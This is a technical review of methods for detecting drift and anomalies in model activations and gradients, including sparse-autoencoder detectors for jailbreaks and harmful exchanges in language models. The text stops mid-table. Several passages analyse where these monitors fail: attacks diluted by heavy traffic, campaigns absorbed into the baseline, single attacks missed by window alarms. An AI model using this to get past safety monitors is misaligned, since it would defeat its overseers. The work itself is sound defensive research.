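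An average over many inputs varies much less than a single score. The mean of n independent scores has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.05 for 400 inputs, so the shift of 0.2 is four standard errors. An alarm that goes off for 1% of unshifted averages would catch about 95% of the shifted ones.

Real inputs are rarely independent. If the 400 inputs come from 40 conversations of ten messages each, with a correlation of 0.5 between messages in the same conversation, they carry only as much information as 73 independent inputs. The shift then amounts to 1.7 standard errors, which is easy to mistake for noise.

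### Comparing a window of activations with the reference set

An operator who doesn't know which statistic will change can compare whole distributions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls this window-level detection, in which a two-sample test compares a batch of recent observations with a reference set. Its tests include the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and maximum mean discrepancy, which checks whether inputs resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set.

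A goodness-of-fit test instead compares one set with a distribution that it treats as known. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025) applied the chi-squared test, the best known of this kind, to activations. They trained three small networks on the MNIST digits and used 10,000 validation images as the reference set. They tested 10,000 other images, which they left unchanged, inverted (swapping black and white) or covered with random noise.

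For each node (one coordinate of the activations), they drew 500 values from the reference images and 500 from the test images. They sorted both sets into 30 equal bins and computed

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

where the expected counts came from the reference values. A test failed if χ² exceeded 49.588, which should happen 1% of the time by chance. Each node had 20 such tests and passed if it passed more than half of them.

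| Network | Accuracy, untouched images | Accuracy, inverted images | Nodes passing, untouched | Nodes passing, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 90.7% | 5.4% | 60.3% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional | 92.8% | 10.7% | 73.8% | 0.5% |
| Vision transformer | 89.0% | 9.7% | 76.8% | 0.4% |

The method separates inverted images from untouched ones without using labels or the networks' answers. However, inversion is an easy case because it reduces accuracy to about chance or below. The noise experiments are more relevant to gradual change, and in them the pass rate and accuracy both fell as the noise increased.

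Too many nodes failed on untouched images. At a 1% level, an unchanged node should pass about 99% of its tests, so nearly every node should pass overall, yet 23 to 40% failed. A likely reason is that the formula treats the expected counts as exact, when here they came from a random draw of 500 values and were as noisy as the observed counts. This roughly doubles χ² when nothing has changed. With all 30 bins well filled, an unchanged node would then fail about 69% of its tests. The actual failure rates were lower, perhaps because activations often fall into only a few bins. Dividing by the sum of the two counts, as the two-sample version of the test does, would correct the error.

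An operator could still base an alarm on the pass rate by comparing it with the rate on undrifted data, ignoring the nominal 1%. But Ayers and colleagues report only one undrifted test set per network, so their figures don't show how much the pass rate varies by chance or how often the alarm would be false.

Storage is also a problem, as Ayers and colleagues acknowledge, because they saved every activation. The fully connected network has 1,024 nodes, so its reference set takes up about 41 MB at four bytes per value. A language model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per residual-stream vector produces 131,072 values per token. Saving them for 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each would take about 1.3 terabytes, even at two bytes per value. Ayers and colleagues suggest keeping only summaries such as the mean and standard deviation. Thirty bin counts per node would also be enough if the operator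 fixes the bin edges in advance.

Larger windows make these tests more sensitive, and eventually too sensitive. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations, which few operators would care about, is 0.4 standard errors after 400 inputs but four after 40,000. Ayers and colleagues used subsets of 500 for this reason. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) instead sets a threshold on the size of the difference, and its Kolmogorov-Smirnov test requires a gap of more than 0.15 between the two cumulative distributions. For normally distributed scores, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations produces a gap of only 0.08, and crossing the threshold takes a shift of about 0.38. This rule avoids alarms over trivial shifts, but it would also miss a shift of 0.2 however long it lasted.

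Two-sample tests can also be used to look for drift within one input. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares a language model's activations on prompt tokens with its activations on response tokens. It pools the two sets and counts the prompt tokens whose nearest neighbour is another prompt token. With 300 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens, about 75% would do so by chance, and a much higher share means that the two sets are separated. The method is intended for detecting hallucinations and machine-written text. An alarm from this test applies to one response and doesn't show whether traffic as a whole has changed.

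### Charting the gradients of the log-likelihood

Tests on activations react to any change in the inputs, including changes that the model handles well. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, look for a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, which they call concept drift. They monitor the gradient of the log-likelihood of the correct answer y with respect to the model's parameters θ:

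s(x, y) = ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

Statisticians call this vector the score, which is unrelated to the anomaly scores discussed so far. It is the negative gradient of the usual training loss.

Training by maximum likelihood chooses the θ that maximizes the average log-likelihood, so the gradient there is zero. The score vectors of the training examples therefore average to zero, although the individual vectors are not zero. Their average also stays at zero, apart from noise and estimation error, on new data with the same relationship between x and y. If that relationship changes, a different θ would usually fit better, so the average score at the old θ moves away from zero.

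For example, suppose a logistic regression model gives certain borrowers a 30% chance of default. The score for its constant term is y − 0.3, where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. If 30% of them default, the average score is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. If 40% default, it is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.1.

The score vector can reveal changes that leave the error rate unchanged. Suppose the default rate rises from 30% to 40% among renters and falls from 30% to 20% among an equal number of homeowners. A classifier that predicts "no default" for all of them is still wrong 30% of the time, but the average score for the parameter attached to renting is no longer zero.

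Single score vectors are noisy, so Zhang and colleagues smooth them with a moving average that gives less weight to older observations:

zₜ = λsₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

They then compute

T² = (zₜ − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (zₜ − s̄)

where s̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the score vectors under normal conditions. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the moving average from its usual value. The chart raises an alarm when T² exceeds a control limit.

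With λ = 0.01, the average has an effective memory of about 100 observations, and its standard deviation is about 7% of a single observation's. A lasting shift of 0.2 standard deviations in one component therefore eventually moves the average by about 2.8 of its own standard deviations. A smaller λ makes smaller shifts detectable but takes longer to respond to large ones.

In a large network, Σ is as hard to estimate for gradients as for activations. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring only some of the parameters, such as those in the last layer, or adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ.

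A test of the chart used data on 196,587 credit card customers from 2003 to 2008, which included the start of the US subprime mortgage crisis. The data from 2003 to 2005 was used to fit the models, the data from 2006 to set the control limit, and the rest for monitoring. The chart signalled consistently from about March 2007, nine months before the stock market began to fall. A chart of the error rate did not signal consistently until about January 2008.

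A customer counted as a non-defaulter only after nine months without a default. The alarm dates already include this wait, so the chart would have given a real warning, though partly about customers who had opened accounts in mid-2006. The example also covers only one crisis, and the detection delay is unknown because nobody knows exactly when the relationship changed.

An alarm can occur even when the relationship hasn't changed. If the model is correct, a change in the inputs alone leaves the mean score at zero, but it can make individual score vectors vary more, which raises T². Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend charting individual components as well. In the credit data, the constant term, adjusted for correlations between parameters, rose steadily, which meant that customers with the same recorded characteristics had become more likely to default.

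### Setting the control limit by bootstrap

Zhang and colleagues fit the model to one part of the data and set the control limit from the T² values on the rest. For a false-alarm rate α of 0.001, the limit is the value that one in 1,000 of them exceeds. A held-out set of 1,000 observations has about one value beyond that point, far too few for a reliable estimate. Successive values of a moving average are also nearly the same, so 1,000 of them contain even less information than 1,000 independent values would.

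Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, simulate many streams from the training data instead. Their procedure has two nested loops:

1. Draw n observations at random, with replacement, from the n training observations, and refit the model to them.
2. Compute score vectors for the observations left out of the draw, about 36.8% of the total, which stand in for future data.
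3. Draw many artificial streams from these score vectors and compute the moving average and T² for each.
4. Repeat from the first step, then set the limit at each time step so that a share α of all the simulated T² values exceeds it.

Refitting accounts for the error in the estimated model, and the artificial streams account for the noise in future data. The operator can also train the final model on all the data.

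The left-out set is small, however, and its own sampling error makes the simulated averages vary too much. Wu and Apley derive a factor to correct for this. With 2,000 training observations and λ = 0.01, the uncorrected variance is eventually about 25% too high, which would make the limit too high and the chart slow to react. (The paper's abstract describes the error as an underestimate of the variance, but the theorem and the reported experiments agree that it is an overestimate.)

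In the first simulation, a linear relationship changed after 200 observations so that half of the new data followed a slightly different line. The intended false-alarm rate was 0.001 per observation. The bootstrapped limit produced a rate close to that, while the older limit produced one above 0.06. In a typical run with the bootstrapped limit, the alarm came at observation 258, the 58th after the change.

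The second simulation used a small neural network that predicted the energy of two masses joined by springs, and the chart monitored the 33 parameters in its last layer. Over 8,000 runs, the bootstrapped limit kept the false alarm rate near or below 0.001, while the older limit gave a rate nearly 100 times too high in the low-noise setting. The older limit also detected the change sooner, which is expected when a limit is too low.

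Wu and Apley say that the older method works much better at a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and that it needs at least 10,000 held-out observations at 0.001. Their own method requires refitting the model many times (100 in the first simulation), which is practical for a small network but not for a whole large language model. An operator of such a model could perhaps refit only a small final layer or a probe.

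Alarm limits are harder to set when data are scarce. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) charts gradients in a model that predicts how a machine will behave. The model's loss is not a log-likelihood, so its mean gradient may not be zero, and the chart instead measures how far gradients depart from their mean on normal data. In one run, the chart detected two abrupt changes after 7 and 13 time steps. It took 239 steps to detect a gradual change in the metal used by a simulated 3D printer.

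After an alarm, the system updated its model and had to set a new limit from a few hundred observations. A limit for a false-alarm rate of 0.0001 would normally need about 10,000 observations, so Chen and colleagues estimated it by fitting a curve to the T² values. Reliability then depended heavily on the update method. Across methods and simulated conditions, false alarms occurred in 0 to 23 of 30 runs, and the chart missed the second change in up to 12. The best method, which trained a few added weights and left the original ones fixed, had false alarms in three runs and never missed the second change. Chen and colleagues call the limit "a statistically motivated reference" and do not claim that it guarantees the intended false-alarm rate.

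### Why the chart needs true labels

All of these charts need to know the correct answer. An operator might try to avoid this by drawing a label at random from the model's own predicted probabilities. But the expected score is then zero for every input x:

E[∇ log p(y|x)] = Σ p(y|x) · ∇p(y|x) / p(y|x) = Σ ∇p(y|x)

= ∇ Σ p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible labels y, whose probabilities always add up to 1. The derivation holds for any input x, so the average is zero for ordinary questions, jailbreaks and random characters. In the borrower example, a model that predicts a 30% default rate would draw a default 30% of the time and appear to be right, regardless of how many borrowers actually defaulted.

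Using the model's most likely label doesn't solve the problem either. Each of those borrowers would score −0.3, so the average would reflect the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. Individual gradients may still vary more or less than usual when the inputs change, but detecting this requires a test of their size or spread rather than their mean.

For a language model, users' text could supply some labels, because each token of a prompt is a real outcome that the model can try to predict from the tokens before it. An operator could then chart the gradient of the prompt's log-likelihood against its usual mean, which requires a backward pass. The chart might show a change in what users write, but someone would have to judge the model's answers to tell whether they were still good. The papers on these charts don't test either approach on a language model.

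### False alarms over time

Engineers describe how long a system runs before a false alarm with the average run length, the mean number of observations up to the first alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of α, the average run length is 1/α. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would therefore raise a false alarm about every 100 hours, or roughly every four days.

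The formula doesn't apply to a chart based on a moving average, because a T² value above the limit tends to be followed by others. If false alarms occur at 0.1% of observations but in runs of 20, a new run begins about once every 20,000 observations. Wu and Apley don't report average run lengths because simulating them with their method would take too much computation. Their figures show that the limit is accurate at each point in time, but not how often an operator would have to investigate.

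False alarms also add up across tests. In k independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. For 50 tests at α = 1%, this is 39%. This holds whether the operator tests one statistic in 50 separate windows or 50 independent statistics in one window. The problem is serious for activations because they have so many coordinates. Testing 4,096 of them at 1% would give about 41 false alarms per window.

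The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, but this reduces sensitivity. Suppose that one of 1,024 coordinates shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. Testing only that coordinate, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would detect the shift in 95% of windows of 400 inputs. If the operator tests all 1,024 coordinates and wants a 1% false-alarm rate overall, detection falls to about 40%, and restoring it to 95% would require windows of about 875 inputs.

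Another remedy, used by the connected-vehicle system, is to raise a drift alarm only when three detectors agree: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a test for a lasting change in the mean, and a count of outliers by Mahalanobis distance. This makes false alarms rarer, but not as rare as independent detectors would, because all three use the same data. The system also misses any change that even one of the detectors misses.

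### Campaigns and single attacks

The drift studies tested changes that no attacker caused, such as image noise, a financial crisis and a different metal. The argument for using their methods against a coordinated campaign is therefore based on arithmetic rather than on tests of one.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks and that each scores two standard deviations higher than a benign input would. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches about 37 of them, along with 99 benign inputs. The attacks raise the window's mean by only 0.02 standard deviations, or two standard errors, which is weak evidence. The number of alarms is stronger evidence, because normal traffic would produce about 100, give or take 10, and 136 is 3.6 standard deviations above that. Counting outliers can therefore work better than averaging when attacks are rare but fairly strong. It also works when attacks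 push activations in opposite directions, since those shifts would cancel out in a mean.

Neither statistic shows that anyone coordinated the inputs. A product launch or an influx of users writing in another language could trigger the same alarm. An investigator would have to check whether the inputs behind the alarm had similar wording or came from related accounts. If the campaign was already under way when the operator collected the reference set, the alarm may not go off, because the attacks are part of the baseline.

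A single attack barely changes a window's average. An input that scores ten standard deviations above normal raises the average of 400 inputs by only 0.025 standard deviations, or half a standard error, although a check on that input alone would flag it. Window alarms also come too late to block the first attacks of a campaign, because the model has already answered them.

Heavy traffic can hide a campaign in the same way. Among a million inputs, the same 100 attacks would raise the mean by only 0.2 standard errors and the number of alarms by about 0.4 standard deviations. Testing each account separately would make a campaign concentrated in a few accounts easier to detect, but with 10,000 accounts and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 100 innocent accounts would trigger an alarm in every round.

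## Sparsity checks on activations

To stop a single attack, an operator has to check each input individually. The check that needs the least compute counts how many units in a layer are active. Suppose ordinary inputs activate an average of 100 of a layer's 1,000 ReLU units, with a standard deviation of 10. An input that activates 135 units is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The operator needs to store only the mean and standard deviation to detect it.

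Training tunes each unit to patterns that are common in the training data, and an ordinary input matches a few of these patterns well. An unfamiliar input may match none of them well but many of them slightly, so more units switch on weakly. A jailbreak may also switch on more units because it contains more material, such as a role-play scenario wrapped around a harmful request. But unfamiliar inputs and jailbreaks may not always switch on more units than ordinary inputs. A blank image is unfamiliar but would probably switch on fewer units than a photograph, and a long harmless prompt may switch on as many as a jailbreak because it also contains a lot of material.

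DICE, an early use of sparsity in this field published by Yiyou Sun and Yixuan Li in 2021, removes weak signals instead of counting them. In an image classifier's last layer, it keeps the weights that usually contribute most to each class and drops the rest. Unfamiliar images tend to activate units that matter little for the predicted class, and the small contributions from these units add noise to the class scores. Removing that noise helps a confidence score better separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

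The entries of a transformer's residual stream have no off state, so a sparsity check would need a cut-off to decide which ones count as active. The resulting count would be hard to interpret because each entry helps represent many different concepts.

### Three signals from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves this problem by rewriting each activation in terms of units that are usually off. It is a small network, trained separately, that turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths z and then tries to rebuild x from them:

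z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where the first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises switching features on. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained one on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It turns 4,096 coordinates into 16,384 features, of which only 66 are active on average.

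The penalty applies only during training, so the SAE is trained to represent normal activations with few features but isn't trained to do the same for unusual ones. An unusual activation can differ from normal ones in how many features fire, which ones fire, or how badly the SAE reconstructs it. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Normal activations lie along the third direction. The table ignores the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes.

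| Activation | Features that fire, with strengths | Reconstruction error | What is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | third (5) | 0 | nothing |
| (4, 3) | first (1.75), third (3.75) | 0 | how many fire |
| (5, 0) | first (5) | 0 | which one fires |
| (3, −4) | first (3) | 4 | which one fires, and the error |

All four activations have length 5, so a check on length could not distinguish them. However, none of the three signals would detect (9, 12), which activates only the usual feature but at three times its usual strength.

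The choice of SAE limits which signals are available. A top-k SAE keeps the k strongest features for every input and sets the others to zero, so the number of active features is practically constant. An SAE trained with the penalty above lets this number vary, but its normal value depends on the particular SAE. Chen and colleagues' SAEs for the Llama model averaged 9 to 66 active features, depending on the size of the penalty. An operator who retrains the SAE therefore has to measure the baseline again.

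### Counting features in misspelt text

It is hard to know which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model trained on much of the internet. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a small GPT-2 model only on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories without typos. They then added typos to a varying share of the words in a text, one per word, and counted the distinct SAE features that fired over the whole text. The count rose almost steadily with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo.

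The model read one character at a time and the typos did not change the length of the text, so the extra features can't be due to a longer input. A second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, lacks this control. In that experiment, a typo often breaks a familiar word into several tokens, and the number of distinct features in a prompt tends to rise with the number of tokens. Misspelling 75% of the words in a set of exam questions chosen to be absent from training data raised the feature count by about 10%, but some of that increase may be due to the extra tokens.

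For detection, Suresh and colleagues combine the signals in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i fires. A feature that fires on 1% of them has a weight of 4.6, one that fires on 10% has a weight of 2.2, and one that fires on half has a weight of 0. The second term is therefore large when rare features fire strongly. The table gives the AUROC for telling misspelt stories from clean ones.

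| Score | 20% of words misspelt | 80% of words misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

With 80% of words misspelt, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean score for unaltered texts caught 99.8% of the altered texts, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. A threshold at three standard deviations caught 88.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. The milder shift, with an AUROC of 0.815, is much harder to detect. If the scores for altered and unaltered texts followed normal distributions with equal standard deviations, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 35% of the altered texts.

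SAEs trained from different random starting points gave nearly identical distributions of the energy score, even though such SAEs learn different individual features. But a high score indicates only that the input is unfamiliar. Clean stories averaged 527.9, stories with half their words misspelt averaged 568.7, and Shakespeare averaged 600.4. The separation was also weaker on Llama, whose training data probably included many typos.

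### FreqMask-KM step by step

Chen and colleagues' main method, FreqMask-KM, looks for harmful exchanges without being fitted to any examples of them. It works as follows:

1. Let the model answer about 165,000 safe prompts, and record the residual-stream vector at the last token of each response.
2. Convert each vector into 16,384 feature strengths with an SAE trained on safe data.
3. Group the results into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, a standard method that places each point with the nearest cluster average, or centroid.
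4. Find the features that fire on the largest share of safe inputs, keep the top 25 to 400 depending on the model, and ignore the rest. This selection is the mask.
5. For a new input, find the nearest centroid, then add up the absolute differences from it over the kept features. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, if m is a vector with a 1 for each kept feature and a 0 for each of the others, and μ is the nearest centroid, the score is

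s(x) = Σ mᵢ |zᵢ − μᵢ|

For example, suppose that there are four features and two clusters, and that the mask keeps three features.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe inputs on which it fires | 95% | 60% | 40% | 1% |
| Centroid A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Centroid B | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| New input | 9 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The new input is closer to centroid A than to centroid B, with Euclidean distances of 5.8 and 10.1. The mask drops feature 4, so the score is |9 − 4| + |2 − 2| + |0 − 0| = 5. A more typical input, such as (5, 1, 0, 0), would score 2, so a threshold of 4 would separate the two inputs.

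Feature 4 almost never fires on safe inputs but fires strongly here. FreqMask-KM excludes it because the method treats rare features as noise. The energy score treats them as the best evidence, so it would give Feature 4 more weight than any other feature.

Because the method reads the last token of the response, it can raise an alarm only after the model has finished answering. The safe data include refusals of jailbreak attempts, so the method treats a refused attack as normal. Detecting failed attempts would require a different check.

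A second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features the SAE needs to rebuild each cluster's activations. It may then adjust the SAE for each cluster with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. A new input's score is the reconstruction error from its cluster's version of the SAE. Fitting takes about an hour on one older graphics card, compared with ten minutes for FreqMask-KM.

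Chen and colleagues tested both methods on harmful requests from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and jailbreaks from HarmBench. The table averages the results over their five larger models, which have 8 to 26 billion parameters. The Gaussian mixture method represents normal activations as a combination of 10 to 100 Gaussian distributions and flags activations that are improbable under it.

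| Method | Input | Average AUROC | Average detection at 5% false alarms | Range of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | SAE features | 0.904 | 47.2% | 26.4–67.5% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | SAE reconstruction | 0.909 | 61.5% | 45.0–71.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | original activations | 0.893 | 47.7% | 40.9–64.1% |
| Gaussian mixture | original activations | 0.903 | 60.7% | 38.1–72.5% |
| Supervised probe | SAE features | 0.986 | 94.3% | 90.5–96.4% |

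On the five larger models, FreqMask-KM catches between a quarter and two-thirds of unsafe examples at a false-alarm rate that is already high for a busy service. On a sixth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it caught 28.7%. The supervised probe was trained on unsafe examples, so its results show what the activations contain rather than what a label-free method should be able to reach. Chen and colleagues attribute the AUROC gap of 0.04 to 0.08 between the two methods to not assuming that the operator knows the attacks in advance. The gap looks much larger at a fixed false-alarm rate, where the probe catches twice as many unsafe examples as FreqMask-KM.

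### Whether sparsity does the work

These methods rely on the claim that safe activations are locally sparse, meaning that similar inputs use largely the same few features. If so, a detector needs to learn only a few dimensions in each neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues counted how many directions account for 90% of the variation among safe inputs. Within a typical cluster on three of the models, 18 to 22 directions were enough, out of 16,384 features.

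The premise therefore seems sound, but it is less clear that detection depends on it. The Gaussian mixture and the Mahalanobis distance use the original activations, with no SAE or mask, and the mixture matches FreqMask-KM on average AUROC and beats it on detection. Chen and colleagues reply that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, even if only implicitly. This claim is hard to test because any rival method's success would count as evidence for it. A simpler explanation may be that the data has few effective dimensions. Even without clusters or masks, 43 to 78 directions covered 90% of the variation in the SAE features on the same three models.

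Switching the mask off is a more direct test. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues searched again for the best number of clusters.

| Model | AUROC without mask | AUROC with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.776 | 0.762 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.781 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.766 | 0.856 |

The mask makes a large difference on two models and little on the other four. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models represent more concepts in each activation and so need the mask more. Two models are weak evidence for a trend with size, especially since they also come from different families. On Llama, masks of 400, 800 and 1,600 features all gave 0.937, plausibly because the extra features almost never fire.

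The results for local masks also fit the theory poorly. If the features that a neighbourhood shares are what matter, choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster should beat using one mask for all clusters. It did much worse, with an average AUROC of 0.790 against 0.904 for the single mask. LearnedMask-LoRA also uses a mask for each cluster and reached 0.909, so local masks can work, but their advantage over a global mask is at best slight.

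FreqMask-KM also does not seem to depend on which features fire. Within a cluster, Chen and colleagues compared the features that fire on most safe inputs with those that fire on most unsafe ones. The median overlap was at least 94% on every model, so the score mainly reflects how strongly the shared features fire, as with feature 1 in the example. However, they compared only features inside the mask, which were selected because they fire often on safe data, so rare features outside the mask could still differ.

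There is better evidence that an SAE can help weak detectors. CVDD, which measures the distance to the nearest of several learned centres, scored 0.692 on the original activations and 0.806 on SAE features. The Mahalanobis distance on the original activations still scored well above that, so a good detector does not need an SAE.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a FreqMask-KM detector fitted to a finite safe sample differs from one fitted to unlimited safe data. The sample size needed to select the right features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. At 95% confidence, and with everything else equal, doubling the SAE to 32,768 features would require only about 5% more data. This helps to explain why the method works with so many features. The theorem treats the SAE as fixed and covers only safe inputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that local sparsity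 alone doesn't imply that unsafe inputs will score higher.

In practice, the method is sensitive to its settings:

- On Ministral, the AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but about 0.77 with 25 or 100.
- On Qwen3, it was 0.915 with a mask of 200 features and 0.378 with a mask of 50, while GPT-oss did better with 50 than with 200.
- On Llama, reading layer 25 gave 0.956 on jailbreaks and reading layer 24 gave 0.799, although the other settings had been chosen for layer 25.
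- On Gemma, training the SAE for 20 passes over the data instead of ten lowered the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.627.

Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the size of the mask by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to calculate. They also switched off the LoRA adapters on the two models where the adapters had lowered it. They tuned the other methods by AUROC too, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But an operator with no unsafe examples would have to guess the settings and probably get worse results than those in the tables.

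### False alarms on new kinds of harmless input

In the main results, the safe test inputs came from the same sources as the reference set. Chen and colleagues then added two harmless sources that were new to the detector: sentence-completion questions from HellaSwag and everyday help requests from HH-RLHF. They kept the threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on safe inputs from the original sources.

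| Model | False alarms on new sources | After repair | Unsafe inputs caught | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% | 29.5% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 68.1% |

Before the repair, every model flagged more than twice the intended share of the new harmless inputs, and four flagged most of them. Including these inputs among the negatives lowered the AUROC to between 0.265 and 0.750, and on three models it was below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing.

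The detection rates before repair are also far below those in the main results, although the threshold is defined the same way. On Llama, the rate is 13.7% here and 45.7% there, probably because the main results weight the three kinds of unsafe material equally, while this test pools all the examples, so the largest kind dominates. If so, the earlier averages hide at least one kind of harm that the detector almost always misses.

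To repair the detector, Chen and colleagues labelled 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless ones. They used these labels, together with half of the held-out safe inputs, to rescale the scores in each cluster c:

g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c

The values of a_c and b_c are fitted by logistic regression. For clusters with few labels, they are pulled towards values fitted to all clusters together. One threshold on g then replaces the threshold on s. Rescaling every cluster by the same amounts would not help, because it would leave the ranking of the inputs unchanged.

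The repair works well because different kinds of input fall into different clusters. Half of all unsafe inputs fell into two to nine clusters, half of the new harmless inputs fell into one to three, and these two groups of clusters did not overlap on any model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning which clusters are dangerous, with distance from the centroid adding little. CVDD, previously a weak detector, also reached an AUROC of at least 0.89 on four of the six models after the same repair.

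One per cent of the test set amounts to about 3,100 labelled examples of harm, out of some 314,000 unsafe inputs, and about 540 labelled examples from the new harmless sources. With around ten of each, FreqMask-KM reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. In both cases the repaired method needs labels, which may not cover the next kind of attack, and the original method was meant to avoid that weakness. The labelled harmless inputs also came from the same two sources as those in the test, so a third new source could cause false alarms again until someone labelled part of it.

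Even on familiar inputs, a single threshold affects users unequally because false-alarm rates vary by topic. In 71 of the 98 Llama clusters with at least ten safe inputs, no safe input set off the alarm, but in seven others more than half did. A service with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can therefore work normally for most topics but be nearly unusable for a few.

### SAE detectors for images

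Two other methods from 2026 apply SAEs to image classifiers and use the predicted class in place of a cluster. Both use top-k SAEs, which fix the number of active features, so they check which features fire and in what proportions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train one sparse autoencoder for each of several layers. Their method, SAID, compares an image's features with the average features of the class that the classifier predicts. The score is the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over layers, and a low score raises an alarm.

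The cosine is sensitive to different changes than FreqMask-KM's distance. In the four-feature example, the new input (9, 2, 0, 3) has a cosine of 0.92 with centroid A, compared with 0.96 for the typical input (5, 1, 0, 0). Without the rare fourth feature, the new input's cosine would be 0.97, higher than the typical input's, even though feature 1 is more than twice as strong as usual. SAID would therefore catch this input because of the feature that FreqMask-KM ignores.

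With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SAID averaged an AUROC of 0.924 over eight sets of unfamiliar images. The best of seven existing methods reached 0.894. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images (FPR95), SAID missed an average of 26.4% of unfamiliar images, compared with 33.9% for the best existing method. It missed only 3.5% of handwritten digits, but 83.8% of the images in SSB-Hard, which are similar to the classes the model was trained to recognize. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, SAID had no clear advantage.

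Some of SAID's lead may come from reading several layers rather than from the SAEs. Including earlier layers as well as the last raised its AUROC on every test set. Nearest-neighbour detection, which needs no SAE, gained even more from the extra layers, while another distance-based method sometimes got worse. The best layer also depends on how the inputs change. Textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, while images of unfamiliar objects stood out most in the last one.

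Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, use a single vector that summarises the image, the vision transformer's classification token. They found that different classes rely on nearly separate sets of core features. An unfamiliar image usually fires the core features of the class that the model assigns it to, but more weakly and more evenly than a real member of the class would. Their score divides the strengths of the core features by their total, which gives proportions P for the image and Q for the class average, and then computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

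Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

If the class average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the image has (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the divergence is about 0.20. Identical proportions would give zero. Dividing by the total discards the weaker overall firing that Oh and colleagues observed, so the divergence depends only on how the activation is distributed. They report strong results on FPR95 and competitive ones on AUROC.

They also argue for top-k SAEs because, with a sparsity penalty instead, an unfamiliar image might activate many features weakly and so blur its pattern. Suresh and colleagues use that diffuse response as their signal in text. The signs of an unusual input therefore varied: unfamiliar text activated more features, unfamiliar images activated the expected features in the wrong proportions, and harmful exchanges activated familiar features at unusual strengths.

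### Tests on adversarial inputs

Most of this evidence concerns inputs that nobody designed to cause harm.

| Method | What it scores | Harmless or OOD inputs in the tests | Adversarial inputs in the tests |
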